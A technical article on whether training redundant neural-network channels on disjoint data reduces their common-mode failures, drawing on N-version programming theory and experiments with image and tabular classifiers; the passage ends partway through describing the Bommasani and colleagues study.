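# Training redundant neural networks on disjoint data: how much failure dependence it removes

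## Redundant networks and what independent failure would mean

Redundancy, in engineering, means giving one task to several components so that the system still works when one fails. Designers of safety-critical systems apply the idea to neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on numerical weights learned from labelled examples. Nobody can check such a program line by line against a specification, and some of its answers on new inputs will be wrong. A second network on the same task may catch some of those errors, but it catches fewer the more often both networks are wrong on the same inputs. One common proposal for reducing this overlap is to train each network on a separate share of the data.

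The Laboratory for System Dependability's *N-version Machine Learning System* uses the example of a vehicle with two cameras and two image classifiers that has to recognise the traffic signal ahead. The designer can feed one camera's image to two different networks, run copies of one network on the images from both cameras, or give each of two networks its own camera. Each network together with its input is a channel.

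A channel fails on an input when its output differs from the correct label. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) uses the usual definition of system failure for parallel components, which is that all channels are wrong at once. This definition fits a vehicle that brakes if either network detects a pedestrian, though it also raises more false alarms. Other designs compare the outputs. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes the fail-safe pair, common in shutdown systems, in which any disagreement between two channels triggers a safe action. Such a pair can catch even a double error if the two wrong answers differ, so the probability that both channels are wrong is an upper limit on the probability of an undetected error. For tasks that have no safe action, designers often use three channels and a majority vote, which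 can fail when two channels are wrong.

A common-cause failure is the failure of several channels from one shared cause. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration mode affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. For two networks, the shared cause might be glare on a camera that feeds both, a labelling rule that both learned, or a kind of scene missing from all the training data. It can also be the difficulty of the input itself, since a pedestrian half hidden behind a van is hard for any network. One can describe this difficulty by assigning every input x a failure propensity θ(x), the probability that a freshly trained channel gets x wrong. Channels with different faults can also fail together. Bishop describes a NASA experiment in which two dissimilar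 faults produced coincident failures, probably because a change in a sensor's status triggered both.

### Measuring dependence

The joint failure probability is the probability that both channels are wrong on the same input. The conditional failure probability is the probability that the second channel is wrong given that the first is wrong, which equals the joint failure probability divided by the first channel's failure probability. Failures are independent when this conditional probability equals the second channel's overall failure probability, so that an error in one channel doesn't change the probability of an error in the other.

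The error correlation ρ puts the same information on a fixed scale. Give each channel an indicator that equals 1 when the channel is wrong and 0 when it is right; ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two indicators. If both channels fail with probability p, each indicator has variance p(1−p), and their covariance is the joint failure probability minus p². Dividing the covariance by the variance gives ρ, and rearranging gives

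joint failure probability = p² + ρp(1−p).

The p² term is what two independent channels would deliver. The other term is the penalty for dependence. For two channels that each fail on one input in a thousand (p = 0.001), the formula gives:

| Error correlation ρ | Joint failure probability | Joint failures per million inputs | Conditional failure probability | Improvement on one channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
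| 0 | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000-fold |
| 0.01 | 0.000011 | 11 | 1.1% | 91-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.0005 | 500 | 50% | 2-fold |

Here, a correlation of 0.01, which most fields would treat as zero, multiplies the joint failures by eleven. The p² term dominates only while ρ is smaller than p, and Gottschalk and colleagues note that coefficients as low as 0.01 are already rare in nature. Once ρ is much larger than p, the second channel reduces failures by a factor of roughly 1/ρ, however good the channels are. At ρ = 0.5, for example, adding the second channel only halves the failures, even if each channel is made ten times more accurate. Truly independent channels would also spare a developer most of the test mileage needed to demonstrate a very low failure rate.

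Negative correlation, where one channel is more likely to be right when the other is wrong, would do better than independence. Only a slight negative correlation is possible here, because the probability that both channels fail cannot be below zero. At p = 0.001, the lowest possible ρ is about −0.001.

Researchers also report dependence in several other ways, and the values are not directly comparable. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) compares ten measures, all computed from records of which classifier was right on which input. Its "double fault" measure is the joint failure probability. Its "disagreement" measure is the share of inputs on which exactly one of two channels is wrong, which is 2p(1−p)(1−ρ) for equal channels. Disagreement is a poor guide to rare double errors. In the example above, as ρ goes from 0 to 0.01, disagreements fall only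 from 1,998 to 1,978 per million while joint failures rise elevenfold. Yule's Q, also among the ten, is (ad − bc)/(ad + bc), where a and d are the shares of inputs on which both channels are right and both are wrong, and b and c are the shares on which only one is wrong. Like ρ, Q is zero under independence, but it is about 0.84 for the pair with ρ = 0.01. Bishop uses a dependency factor D, the joint failure probability divided by the value that independence predicts. D would be 11 for that pair and about 500 at ρ = 0.5.

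Kuncheva and Whitaker were left doubtful that such measures help much in building real ensembles. A safety argument depends on the joint failure probability, and ρ is useful mainly for comparing experiments with different error rates.

### Where the idea of separate training data came from

The proposal comes from N-version programming, which dates from the late 1970s. Several teams write the same program separately from one specification, the versions run in parallel, and a voter or comparator handles disagreements. Knight and Leveson list early uses. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs drifted apart. A Swedish railway installation turned its signals red when its two programs differed. Calculations of the benefit assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

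In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program and were told not to discuss it with one another. After passing 200 random acceptance tests, each version ran on a million further cases. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected if failures were independent. Eight versions failed together on two of the cases. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and programs from different universities also failed on the same cases.

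One of the shared faults was a geometry error. The program had to decide whether three points lie on a line, which they do when the angle between them is either 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer handled only one of these cases. The error caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed every time the second did. The conditional failure probability therefore depends on which version is known to have failed. Counting this fault alone, the first version fails in 100% of the cases where the second fails, and the second fails in 16% of the cases where the first fails, while ρ is only 0.40. When two channels differ in accuracy, ρ can be moderate even if the more accurate one never fails alone.

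Knight and Leveson wrote that their result held for their application and did not show that N-version programming does not work, only that its reliability may fall short of what independence predicts. Critics objected to the use of students. Bishop adds that the specification contained many OR operations, which can hide internal errors until the same inputs expose them in several versions at once, so the task may have been close to a worst case. He also reports theoretical support for the finding, because failures are dependent if some inputs are more prone to mistakes than others. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. Interest then stayed largely within safety-critical circles, partly because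 each extra version cost about as much as the first. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun experimenting again now that language models write programs cheaply.

Neural networks looked like a way to avoid both the cost and the shared mistakes of conventional multiversion programming. Partridge and Sharkey (1994), in *Neural computing for software reliability*, blamed common faults on "difficult" inputs that all programmers tend to misconstrue in the same way. Because nobody designs a network's solution by hand, they proposed that networks "trained differently" would not show such faults. They presented the work as a feasibility study and wrote that the first results lent the idea credence and showed how to force substantial diversity on a set of networks. Partridge and Yates (1995), in *Engineering reliable neural networks*, wrote that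 neural computing suits a multiversion strategy better than conventional programming does. An engineer can train many networks at little cost, and Partridge and Yates (1996), in *Engineering Multiversion Neural-Net Systems*, recommended training more than needed and then choosing the best subset.

In *Combining diverse neural nets*, a paper aimed at safety-related uses such as fault diagnosis, Sharkey and Sharkey (1997) made the fullest case for varying the training data in particular. They reasoned that the training data determine which function a network learns, whereas networks that start from different random weights and successfully learn the same data tend to end up with the same function, including its errors. Their networks used simulated measurements of a ship's diesel engine to classify it as healthy or as having one of two combustion faults. Among networks trained on the same pressure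 data from different starting weights, error correlations ran from 0.93 to 0.99. Training networks on nine non-overlapping sets of 150 pressure examples each lowered the correlations to between 0.17 and about 0.9. When the networks used different measurements (cylinder pressure, cylinder temperature, or both), three quarters of the correlations were within 0.05 of zero. The highest was 0.77, between networks that both had temperature among their inputs.

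These figures are rough because the test set held only 314 examples and the networks were about 98% accurate, so each correlation rests on five or six errors per network. Their ordering still agreed with what Sharkey and Sharkey had expected. They did not claim that dividing a data set makes networks fail independently. They warned that different samples of one master set can lead to the same function, and that smaller training sets make each network less accurate, which makes overlapping errors more likely. They recommended using data from more than one sensor where possible. Otherwise, they preferred transforming the inputs in different ways to drawing samples.

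Researchers have since revived the multiversion idea for deep learning. In *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, Machida names training data as one source of diversity, but observes that in practice developers use all their data to train the best single model.

### A ladder of data separation

"Separate training data" can mean quite different things. The pool is all the collected and labelled data that a developer can divide. A partition is the share of the pool that goes to one channel, and partitions are disjoint when no record is in two of them. A training run is one execution of the learning procedure, from random starting weights to a finished network; a number called the seed fixes its random choices. The table orders the options roughly by how much they separate.

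| Arrangement | What differs between the channels | What the channels still share |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, another seed | Starting weights and the order of the examples | Every training record |
| Random split | The individual records, assigned by chance | Often nearly identical records, and everything about how the pool came to be |
| Grouped split | Whole groups of related records, such as complete drives or locations | The fleet, the region, the selection and labelling rules |
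| Separate sourcing | The process that gathered the data, such as the fleet or the region | The definition of the task, and often the type of sensor |
| Different sensor | The physical quantity measured, such as light or radar echoes | Often the same drives and the same labels |

A random split can produce disjoint partitions that contain nearly the same data. For example, if a developer randomly splits video frames recorded by a fleet of cars, near-duplicate frames taken a fraction of a second apart will often land in different partitions. A grouped split prevents this by keeping each drive whole, provided that the developer has chosen the right unit. If two cars drove down the same street on the same morning, grouping by drive can still put that street in both partitions.

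The order of the last two rows is debatable, because separate sourcing and a different sensor vary different things. A camera and a radar on one car record the same streets in the same weather, and an annotator may well label both recordings from the camera image. Two fleets in different countries record different streets, but they may use the same camera model and so share its weakness in low sun. A designer can combine separate sourcing with a different sensor, and can add either to a different seed or network architecture.

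## What theory says a random split can remove

A random split changes only which records each channel learns from, so it helps only to the extent that the overlap in the channels' errors comes from that choice. In the 1980s, software engineers developed a theory of joint failure for separately written programs, and it applies to trained networks almost unchanged.

### From failure propensity to joint failure

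Whether a trained network fails on an input x depends on x, the training sample S and the seed. If many networks are trained on the same S with different seeds, θ_S(x) is the share that fail on x. Averaging θ_S(x) over all samples of the same size that the same collection process could have produced gives the failure propensity θ(x). Averaging θ(x) over the inputs the system receives in use gives p, the failure probability of one channel.

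Take two networks with independent samples and independent seeds, and give both the same input x. Nothing else connects them, so they fail together with probability θ(x)². The joint failure probability is the average of this over inputs, written E[θ(x)²]. Since a variance is the average of a square minus the square of the average,

joint failure probability (independent samples) = E[θ(x)²] = p² + Var θ(x).

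Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, derived this for programs. Their θ(x) is the proportion of a population of programmers whose program would fail on input x. Here, training runs replace programmers, and the algebra is the same. They also proved that the versions fail independently only if θ(x) has the same value for practically every input. Separating the programming teams or the training samples therefore isn't enough to make failures independent.

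Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain the result in *Modelling software design diversity*. When one version fails on an unknown input, the input is probably hard, so the other version is more likely to fail too. In their worked example, 99% of inputs never cause a failure, and the rest have failure probabilities θ(x) between 0.1 and 0.7. A single program fails with probability p = 0.0058. Two independently written programs fail together with probability 0.0037, about 110 times the probability if their failures were independent. The error correlation in this model is ρ = Var θ(x) / [p(1−p)], which is 0.64 in this example.

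Now let both networks learn from the same sample and differ only in their seeds. For a given x and S they fail together with probability θ_S(x)². Averaging over samples gives θ(x)² + Var_S θ_S(x), because θ(x) is the average of θ_S(x). Averaging over inputs as well gives

joint failure probability (shared sample) = p² + Var θ(x) + E_x[Var_S θ_S(x)].

The last term comes from sharing the sample, and it is the only term that independent samples remove. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, found the same term when they studied two programs debugged with one shared set of test cases. A weakness in the shared tests leaves faults in both programs, which makes them more alike than separate testing would. For any one input, the term is at most 0.25, which it reaches when half of the possible test sets leave every program failing on that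 input and the other half leave none failing.

The seed fits into the same scheme. The variance of a channel's error indicator, p(1−p), is the sum of three parts:

p(1−p) = Var θ(x) + E_x[Var_S θ_S(x)] + E[θ_S(x)(1−θ_S(x))].

The variance in failures comes from differences between inputs, between training samples and between seeds. Two identical copies of a network share all three, so ρ = 1. Retraining one copy with another seed removes the seed part from ρ, and also giving it an independent sample removes the sample part. The input part, Var θ(x), remains however often the developer draws new samples from the same source.

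These quantities are averages over many possible pairs of networks. Littlewood and colleagues warn that a particular pair can do better or worse, so developers still have to measure the pair they built.

### When the choice of sample matters

Suppose a network handles a rare kind of scene correctly if its sample contains at least one example, and otherwise fails. If a sample contains λ examples on average, the probability that it contains none is about e^(−λ), which is θ(x) for such scenes. The sample term, θ(x)(1−θ(x)), peaks at 0.25 when λ is about 0.7, where a sample has an even chance of including such a scene. The term is small when nearly every sample includes one (0.007 at λ = 5) or nearly every sample lacks one (0.01 at λ = 0.01).

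This is why the sample term tends to shrink as the data grow. Large samples from one source resemble one another, so the networks trained on them fail on mostly the same inputs. However, the argument doesn't establish how fast the term shrinks for deep networks. Some scenes may also be rare enough to be near the peak however large the sample is.

So far each channel has had a sample of the same size, whether shared or not. A developer with a fixed pool instead has to choose between giving both channels the whole pool and giving each of them half. Splitting the pool does not change the probability that both channels fail on the rare scene, because both halves lack the scene only when the whole pool lacks it. However, each channel alone fails on it more often.

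Popov and Littlewood similarly argue that if tests take little effort to run, it makes more sense to run both test sets on both programs than to give each program its own set. They assume that testing never introduces a fault, but training data can. If a mislabelled record causes a fault in any network trained on it, splitting the data confines that fault to one of the two channels.

### Why a split pool only approximates independent samples

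Two random halves of a data pool are independent samples if every record is an independent draw. Video frames from a fleet's drives don't meet this condition, and after a random split both channels still learn from nearly all of the same drives.

The formula for a shared sample covers this case with a small change. Write C for the collection of drives that the fleet happened to record, and θ_C(x) for the average failure probability on x of networks trained on random partitions of C. The joint failure probability is then roughly

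p² + Var θ(x) + E_x[Var_C θ_C(x)].

Which drives the fleet happened to record affects both channels. A random split removes only the variation between partitions of the same drives, which may be small when frames from the same drive look alike. A grouped split also removes the shared effect of which drives were recorded, to the extent that the drives are independent.

Popov and Littlewood suggest that their method can describe any influence that several versions share. A clarification sent to all the programming teams works like a shared test set, and a wrong instruction sent to them all works like one that makes every version fail on the inputs the instruction concerns. A mistaken labelling guideline for a pool of images would be such an instruction. It affects the labels before the pool is split, so it reaches every partition.

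### A blind spot in the pool

The samples that define θ(x) come from the collection process, while the inputs come from actual use. The derivation works even if the two differ. Suppose that 0.1% of the inputs in use are of a kind absent from the pool, and that any network trained on the pool fails on these with probability 0.9. On all other inputs it fails with probability 0.001. Then

p = 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0019,

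joint failure probability = 0.001 × 0.9² + 0.999 × 0.001² ≈ 0.00081.

Independent channels with the same p would fail together with probability 0.0000036, so the true probability is about 225 times higher. The error correlation is about 0.43, and adding the second channel reduces failures only 2.3-fold. These numbers stay the same however the pool is divided, because the missing kind of input is not in the pool.

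The table varies the size of the blind spot and keeps the other assumptions.

| Share of inputs in the blind spot | Failure probability of one channel | Joint failures per million inputs | Multiple of the independent value | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0010 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.0011 | 82 | 69 | 0.07 |
| 0.1% | 0.0019 | 811 | 225 | 0.43 |
| 1% | 0.0100 | 8,101 | 81 | 0.81 |

A blind spot covering one input in ten thousand barely lowers the accuracy of a single channel, but it multiplies joint failures by 82. Testing on held-out data from the same pool would not expose it, because that data contains no blind-spot inputs. The developer would measure the values in the table's top row and conclude that the channels fail independently.

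Better training on ordinary inputs hardly reduces joint failures. With a 0.1% blind spot, halving the failure probability on all other inputs still leaves about 810 joint failures per million and raises ρ to 0.58. Adding channels reduces joint failures slowly. Ten networks trained on ten partitions would still all fail together on 35% of the blind-spot inputs (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

A three-way majority vote improves on a single network only for inputs x where θ(x), the probability that a single network fails, is below one half. By Eckhardt and Lee's formula, at least two of three networks fail on x with probability 3θ(x)² − 2θ(x)³. For θ(x) = 0.9 this is 0.97, so the vote is wrong more often than a single network.

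### Channels with different sources

With separate sourcing, the two channels no longer have the same failure propensity. Let θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) be the propensities for networks trained on data from sources A and B, with averages p_A and p_B. On a given input the networks fail together with probability θ_A(x)θ_B(x), and averaging over inputs gives

joint failure probability = E[θ_A(x)θ_B(x)] = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

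Littlewood and Miller (1989) introduced this version of the model, for programs written by different methods, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens when inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and the two then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

If each source has its own 0.1% blind spot and the two do not overlap, joint failures drop from 811 to about 2.8 per million, with the same failure probabilities as before. That is slightly fewer than the 3.6 that independence would give. If a tenth of each blind spot lies within the other, joint failures rise to about 84 per million, nearly all of them from the overlap. How much a second source helps therefore depends mostly on how much of the first one's blind spot it covers.

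A random split is the least favourable case of this model. Because it assigns records to partitions at random, θ_A and θ_B are the same function and the covariance equals the variance. The same is true of a grouped split that assigns whole drives at random. Splitting by region or season would make the propensities differ, but only for regions and seasons in the pool.

A mixed pair of one A channel and one B channel never has a higher joint failure probability than the average for two A channels and two B channels. But Littlewood and colleagues point out that if B's data are much poorer, two A channels can still fail together less often than the mixed pair. They also doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation between the propensities from Knight and Leveson's data. They found a negative one only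 in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived.

### The agreement property

Var θ(x) must be measured empirically for real networks, and estimating it directly requires training many of them. *Distributional Generalization* (Nakkiran and Bansal, 2020) reports a regularity that gives some information about it from a single pair of networks. It found that interpolating classifiers, which fit every example in their training set, reproduce the pattern of their training labels on new inputs, including label errors.

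In one experiment, the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, were relabelled as either animals or objects, and 30% of the cats were mislabelled as objects. A network trained on these labels classified roughly 30% of new cats as objects, and its results on other animals were largely unaffected, although the training labels did not identify which images were cats.

Label noise of this kind can make channels fail together even when they share no training records. If every cat has the same 30% chance of being misread, two networks trained on separate halves of the noisy data will both misread the same 9% of cats. Cats are a tenth of the images, so each channel misreads 3% of all images and both misread the same 0.9%, ten times what independence predicts. It is less certain that every cat has the same chance of being misread. In a preliminary test with handwritten digits,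 Nakkiran and Bansal trained 100 classifiers on random subsets with fresh label noise, and for most individual images the share of classifiers giving each answer was close to the noise rate.

Nakkiran and Bansal conjectured that two classifiers of the same type, trained on independent samples, agree with each other about as often as each is right. This agreement property should hold if a network's outputs on new inputs look like another draw of the labels, because a second network should then match those outputs about as often as it matches the true labels. Accuracy alone doesn't guarantee it. Two networks that are each right half the time on a ten-class task could agree much less than half the time if their errors were unrelated, or much more if they made the same mistakes.

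To test the conjecture, they trained pairs of ResNet18s, a standard image network, on disjoint random subsets of up to 25,000 training images each. The images came from CIFAR-10 and from CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. They then compared each pair's agreement on test images with its accuracy. They did the same with kernel methods, which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples, on CIFAR-10 and on clothing pictures from Fashion-MNIST. They also trained decision trees on 92 smaller tasks. Agreement was close to accuracy throughout, even for inaccurate classifiers, though some kernel results deviated a little.

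Nakkiran and Bansal trained 100 networks on random subsets of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and recorded how many classified each test image correctly, which gives an estimate of 1 − θ(x). The resulting estimates of θ(x) did not cluster at 0 and 0.9, as they would if every image were either easy, so that all networks got it right, or hard, so that all networks guessed at random among the ten classes.

The property also fails for individual inputs. For a kernel classifier trained on 1,000 images, average accuracy and average agreement over the test set differed by only 0.008. For a typical image they differed by 0.133, in one direction or the other, and these differences mostly cancelled in the average. Agreement between two channels is therefore a poor sign that either is right about a given image. On images where agreement is much higher than accuracy, the networks often make the same mistake.

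### What agreement implies for joint failure

Let both channels have error rate e. Let d be the probability that they disagree and s the probability that they give the same wrong answer. They agree either when both are right, which has probability 1 − 2e + (joint failure probability), or when they give the same wrong answer. Setting the sum equal to 1 − d and rearranging gives

joint failure probability = 2e − d − s.

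This holds for any two classifiers with the same error rate. If the agreement property holds exactly, then d = e and

joint failure probability = e − s.

The channels cannot give the same wrong answer more often than both are wrong, so s is at most the joint failure probability, which is therefore at least e/2. When one channel fails, the other also fails at least half the time, so adding the second channel can at best halve the failures. With only two classes, any two wrong answers are the same, so the joint failure probability is exactly e/2. A fail-safe pair that acts on any disagreement misses only the errors counted in s, which can be anywhere from zero to e/2 under the property.

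The lower limit of e/2 follows from the property and is only as accurate as the property. Without the property, the lower limit is e − d/2. At an error rate of 0.3, a deviation of 0.01 in d hardly matters. At an error rate of 0.001, a deviation of 0.001 lowers the limit from half the error rate to zero. The experiments therefore do not establish that a second channel can at most halve failures at the error rates that safety-critical systems need. For error rates above one half, the limit of e/2 is weaker than what independence implies.

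### Disagreement without separate data

If disjoint data were the main source of disagreement, two networks trained on the same data should disagree much less. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues tested this in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), using ResNet18 networks trained on 10,000 images each.

| What differs between the two networks | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 disagreement | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 disagreement |
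|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and starting weights | 0.336 | 0.348 | 0.679 | 0.695 |
| Data only | 0.341 | 0.354 | 0.682 | 0.698 |
| Starting weights only | 0.337 | 0.307 | 0.681 | 0.595 |
| Order of the examples only | 0.335 | 0.302 | 0.679 | 0.588 |

In deep image classifiers, different starting weights alone produced 88% of the disagreement on CIFAR-10 that different weights and different data produced together, and 86% on CIFAR-100. In Sharkey and Sharkey's small engine-fault networks, by contrast, new starting weights alone barely changed the errors.

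These figures also put a rough ceiling on the sample term. For CIFAR-10 networks that differ only in starting weights, 2e − d, which equals the joint failure probability plus s, is 0.367. When the networks also train on different data, the sum is 0.324. By the variance argument that produced the sample term, sharing a sample can only raise the joint failure probability and s, so separate data lowered the joint failure probability by at most 0.043. With shared data, that probability was at least 0.184, half of 0.367. Separate data of the same size therefore removed no more than about a quarter of the joint failures. The same calculation for CIFAR-100 gives a similar ceiling.

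Jiang and colleagues traced the agreement property to calibration. Suppose 90% of networks would call each image in some group a cat and 10% would call it a dog. The networks are collectively calibrated on this group if 90% of the images really are cats and 10% are dogs. Two randomly chosen networks disagree on such an image with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. A randomly chosen network mislabels a cat with probability 0.1 and a dog with probability 0.9, so its error rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, which is also 0.18. The two rates are equal for any other percentages too, and therefore over the whole test set.

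In the example, both networks are wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, half the error rate. Nine tenths of these joint failures are on the dogs, which most networks mistake for cats. The dogs have a failure propensity of 0.9, so a network trained on a new sample from the same source would usually get them wrong too.

Jiang and colleagues proved that average disagreement and average error differ by at most a measure of calibration error. They did not prove that trained networks are calibrated, and checking this requires labelled data. They also constructed an uncalibrated case in which the two rates are equal, so calibration is not necessary for them to match.

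### Where the property breaks down

Nakkiran and Bansal did not specify which classifiers and tasks the property covers. Their reasoning depends on networks fitting their training data completely, so it doesn't directly apply to networks whose training stops earlier. Jiang and colleagues found larger deviations for simple networks trained on the full MNIST set of handwritten digits, but the property held again when they cut the training set to 2,000 images.

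Jiang and colleagues also used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Both networks in a pair learned from the same images and started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. When they trained and tested on photographs, the error rate was 0.025 and disagreement was about a third higher, at 0.032. The lower limit on the joint failure probability is therefore 0.0084, which is 34% of the error rate instead of half, but still 14 times what it would be if the networks failed independently.

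The largest failures came from inputs unlike the training data. Networks trained on photographs misclassified 67% of cartoons but disagreed on only 21%. By the identity for joint failure, both networks were wrong on at least 57% of the cartoons. They gave the same wrong answer on at least 46%, and comparing their outputs would not have caught those errors. These pairs shared both their training images and their pretrained weights, so the result does not isolate the effect of a split.

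## Experiments with networks trained on disjoint data

The disagreement rate of two networks only sets limits on how often both are wrong. Gottschalk and colleagues measured the error correlation itself, using pairs of small image classifiers. The two networks in a pair had either the same or different training data, the same or different architectures, and the same or different initialisers (the rules for drawing a network's random starting weights). They ran each of the eight combinations ten times on CIFAR-10 and ten times on EMNIST, here a collection of handwritten letters in 26 classes.

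In the pairs with different data, each network was trained on one of two disjoint parts of the training images. The first architecture had two convolutional layers and the second had three. One initialiser drew weights from a uniform distribution and the other from a normal distribution. The table shows four of the eight combinations. The joint failure probabilities, which the original paper does not give, are calculated from the average error rate p and ρ using the formula p² + ρp(1−p).

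| What the two networks had in common | EMNIST error rate | EMNIST ρ | EMNIST joint failures | CIFAR-10 error rate | CIFAR-10 ρ | CIFAR-10 joint failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data, architecture and initialiser | 8.8% | 0.71 | 6.5% | 27.7% | 0.73 | 22.3% |
| Data only | 8.9% | 0.71 | 6.5% | 27.9% | 0.74 | 22.6% |
| Architecture and initialiser | 10.4% | 0.58 | 6.5% | 33.9% | 0.66 | 26.3% |
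| None of the three | 10.4% | 0.58 | 6.5% | 33.7% | 0.65 | 25.9% |

Training the two networks on disjoint data lowered ρ from 0.71 to 0.58 on EMNIST and from about 0.73 to 0.66 on CIFAR-10. Changing the architecture or the initialiser changed ρ by at most about 0.01. In every combination, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the two networks failed independently.

Random starting weights may still matter, even though changing the initialiser had little effect. Both initialisers draw weights at random, so even the networks in the first row presumably started from different weights. Otherwise their ρ would have been close to 1. Adding one layer is a modest change of architecture, so the result may not hold for networks of very different designs.

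### Lower correlation without fewer joint failures

The lower correlation did not reduce joint failures. On EMNIST, the second network was right on about 26% of the images that the first got wrong when both were trained on the same data, and on about 38% when they were trained on different data. But each network also made more errors when they were trained on different data, and the two effects cancelled out. On CIFAR-10, the share of the first network's errors that the second got right rose only from 20% to 22%, while each network's error rate rose by six percentage points, so joint failures increased by about a sixth.

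The EMNIST comparison is too coarse to show a small gain or loss, because ρ varied by about 0.01 between runs. That variation changes the calculated joint failure probability by about 0.1 percentage points.

It is unclear how many images each network was trained on. Gottschalk and colleagues write that they trained all networks on half of the data, so that the pairs with shared data would not benefit from twice as many images. The accuracies are hard to reconcile with this, because a network trained on half of the images should be equally accurate on average whether its partner was trained on the same half or the other half. Yet the networks with shared data were more accurate by 1.5 percentage points on EMNIST and by 6.2 on CIFAR-10. Both gaps are more than eight times the standard deviation between runs.

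The most likely explanation is that the networks with shared data had about twice as many images. If so, the experiment compares the two options open to a developer with a fixed pool, who can train both channels on the whole pool or each on a separate half. But the fall in ρ then reflects both separate records and smaller training sets, so one cannot attribute all of it to the separation. If the training sets were equal in size, some other difference between the two set-ups must have lowered the accuracy.

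### Confident and uncertain answers

If the correlation came only from some images being harder than others, it should disappear among images of equal difficulty. Gottschalk and colleagues tested this with the entropy of the networks' outputs. A classifier's last step, softmax, assigns a probability to every class. The entropy of these probabilities is low when one class gets nearly all of the total and high when several classes share it. The researchers added the two networks' entropies for each image, sorted the images by this sum and divided them into eight bins of equal size.

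| Entropy bin | EMNIST ρ, same data | EMNIST ρ, different data | CIFAR-10 ρ, same data | CIFAR-10 ρ, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (confident) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 8 (most uncertain) | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

(All pairs in this table have the same architecture and initialiser.)

The tests rejected independence even in the most uncertain bin. Entropy is only a rough proxy for the failure propensity θ(x), so each bin still mixes easier and harder images, which could explain some of the remaining correlation.

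Among the confident answers, when one network was wrong the other was nearly always wrong too, and disjoint data hardly changed this. This is partly because an image reaches a low bin only if both networks are confident, and two networks are seldom confident of different answers. These bins probably also contain few errors, but those errors are the most troublesome for a redundant system because a monitor that flags low confidence would miss them.

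On CIFAR-10, disjoint data lowered ρ in the middle bins but made no difference in the most uncertain bin, where networks trained on shared data already differed as much as those trained on disjoint data. This was perhaps because different starting weights were enough to change a close decision.

### Training networks to fail differently

Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to reduce the correlation directly. They trained two networks together on the same EMNIST images and added a penalty, weighted by λ, to the usual training objective. Whenever one network misclassified an image, the penalty discouraged the other from assigning probability to the same wrong answer.

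With no penalty, the average accuracy of the two networks was just over 91%. With λ = 200, ρ fell below 0.3, but accuracy fell to about 72%. The best setting was a mild penalty, λ = 7.5, which brought ρ to about 0.5. Adding the two networks' class probabilities and choosing the class with the highest total gave 93.5% accuracy without the penalty and almost one percentage point more with λ = 7.5. In the most uncertain EMNIST bin, this setting lowered ρ from 0.44 to 0.07. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding fall was only from 0.33 to 0.21.

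With five networks, separate training gave an average ρ of 0.67, and all five were wrong on about 4% of the images. Joint training with λ = 10 lowered ρ to 0.53 and the share of images that all five got wrong to about 3%. With λ = 100, ρ fell further, to 0.43, but all five were wrong on about 7% of the images, and one network's accuracy dropped to 39%. Five networks with the original accuracy and independent errors would all be wrong on only a few images in a million.

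A different penalty, on the correlation itself, produced negative correlations but improved the committees less. A training procedure can lower ρ by making a network worse on images that the other networks get right, which does not improve safety. Anyone who reports a lower ρ therefore has to report the error rates as well.

### Disjoint data at equal training size

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, used a design that keeps the training sizes equal. They were concerned that if many employers or lenders use similar algorithms, they may all reject the same person. They suspected that sharing training data makes this more likely.

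The experiments compared two ways of drawing training data for k models. Under the "fixed" protocol, all k models were trained on the same n randomly drawn records. Under the "disjoint" protocol, kn records were drawn and divided at random, giving each model its own n records. Each model therefore learned from n records under either protocol, and the error rates were nearly identical.

Their measure, the homogenisation ratio, extends Bishop's dependency factor D to any number of models. The ratio is the share of people for whom every model is wrong, divided by the product of the models' error rates.

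Bommasani and colleagues used tabular data about people. German Credit has 1,000 loan contracts, and one model predicted whether a loan was good or bad while the other predicted whether its amount exceeded 2,000. ACS PUMS has survey records of 3.6 million people in the United States, with one model each to predict employment, income relative to the poverty threshold, and health insurance. They used logistic regression, support vector machines, boosted decision trees and small neural networks, and averaged each result over 25 trials.

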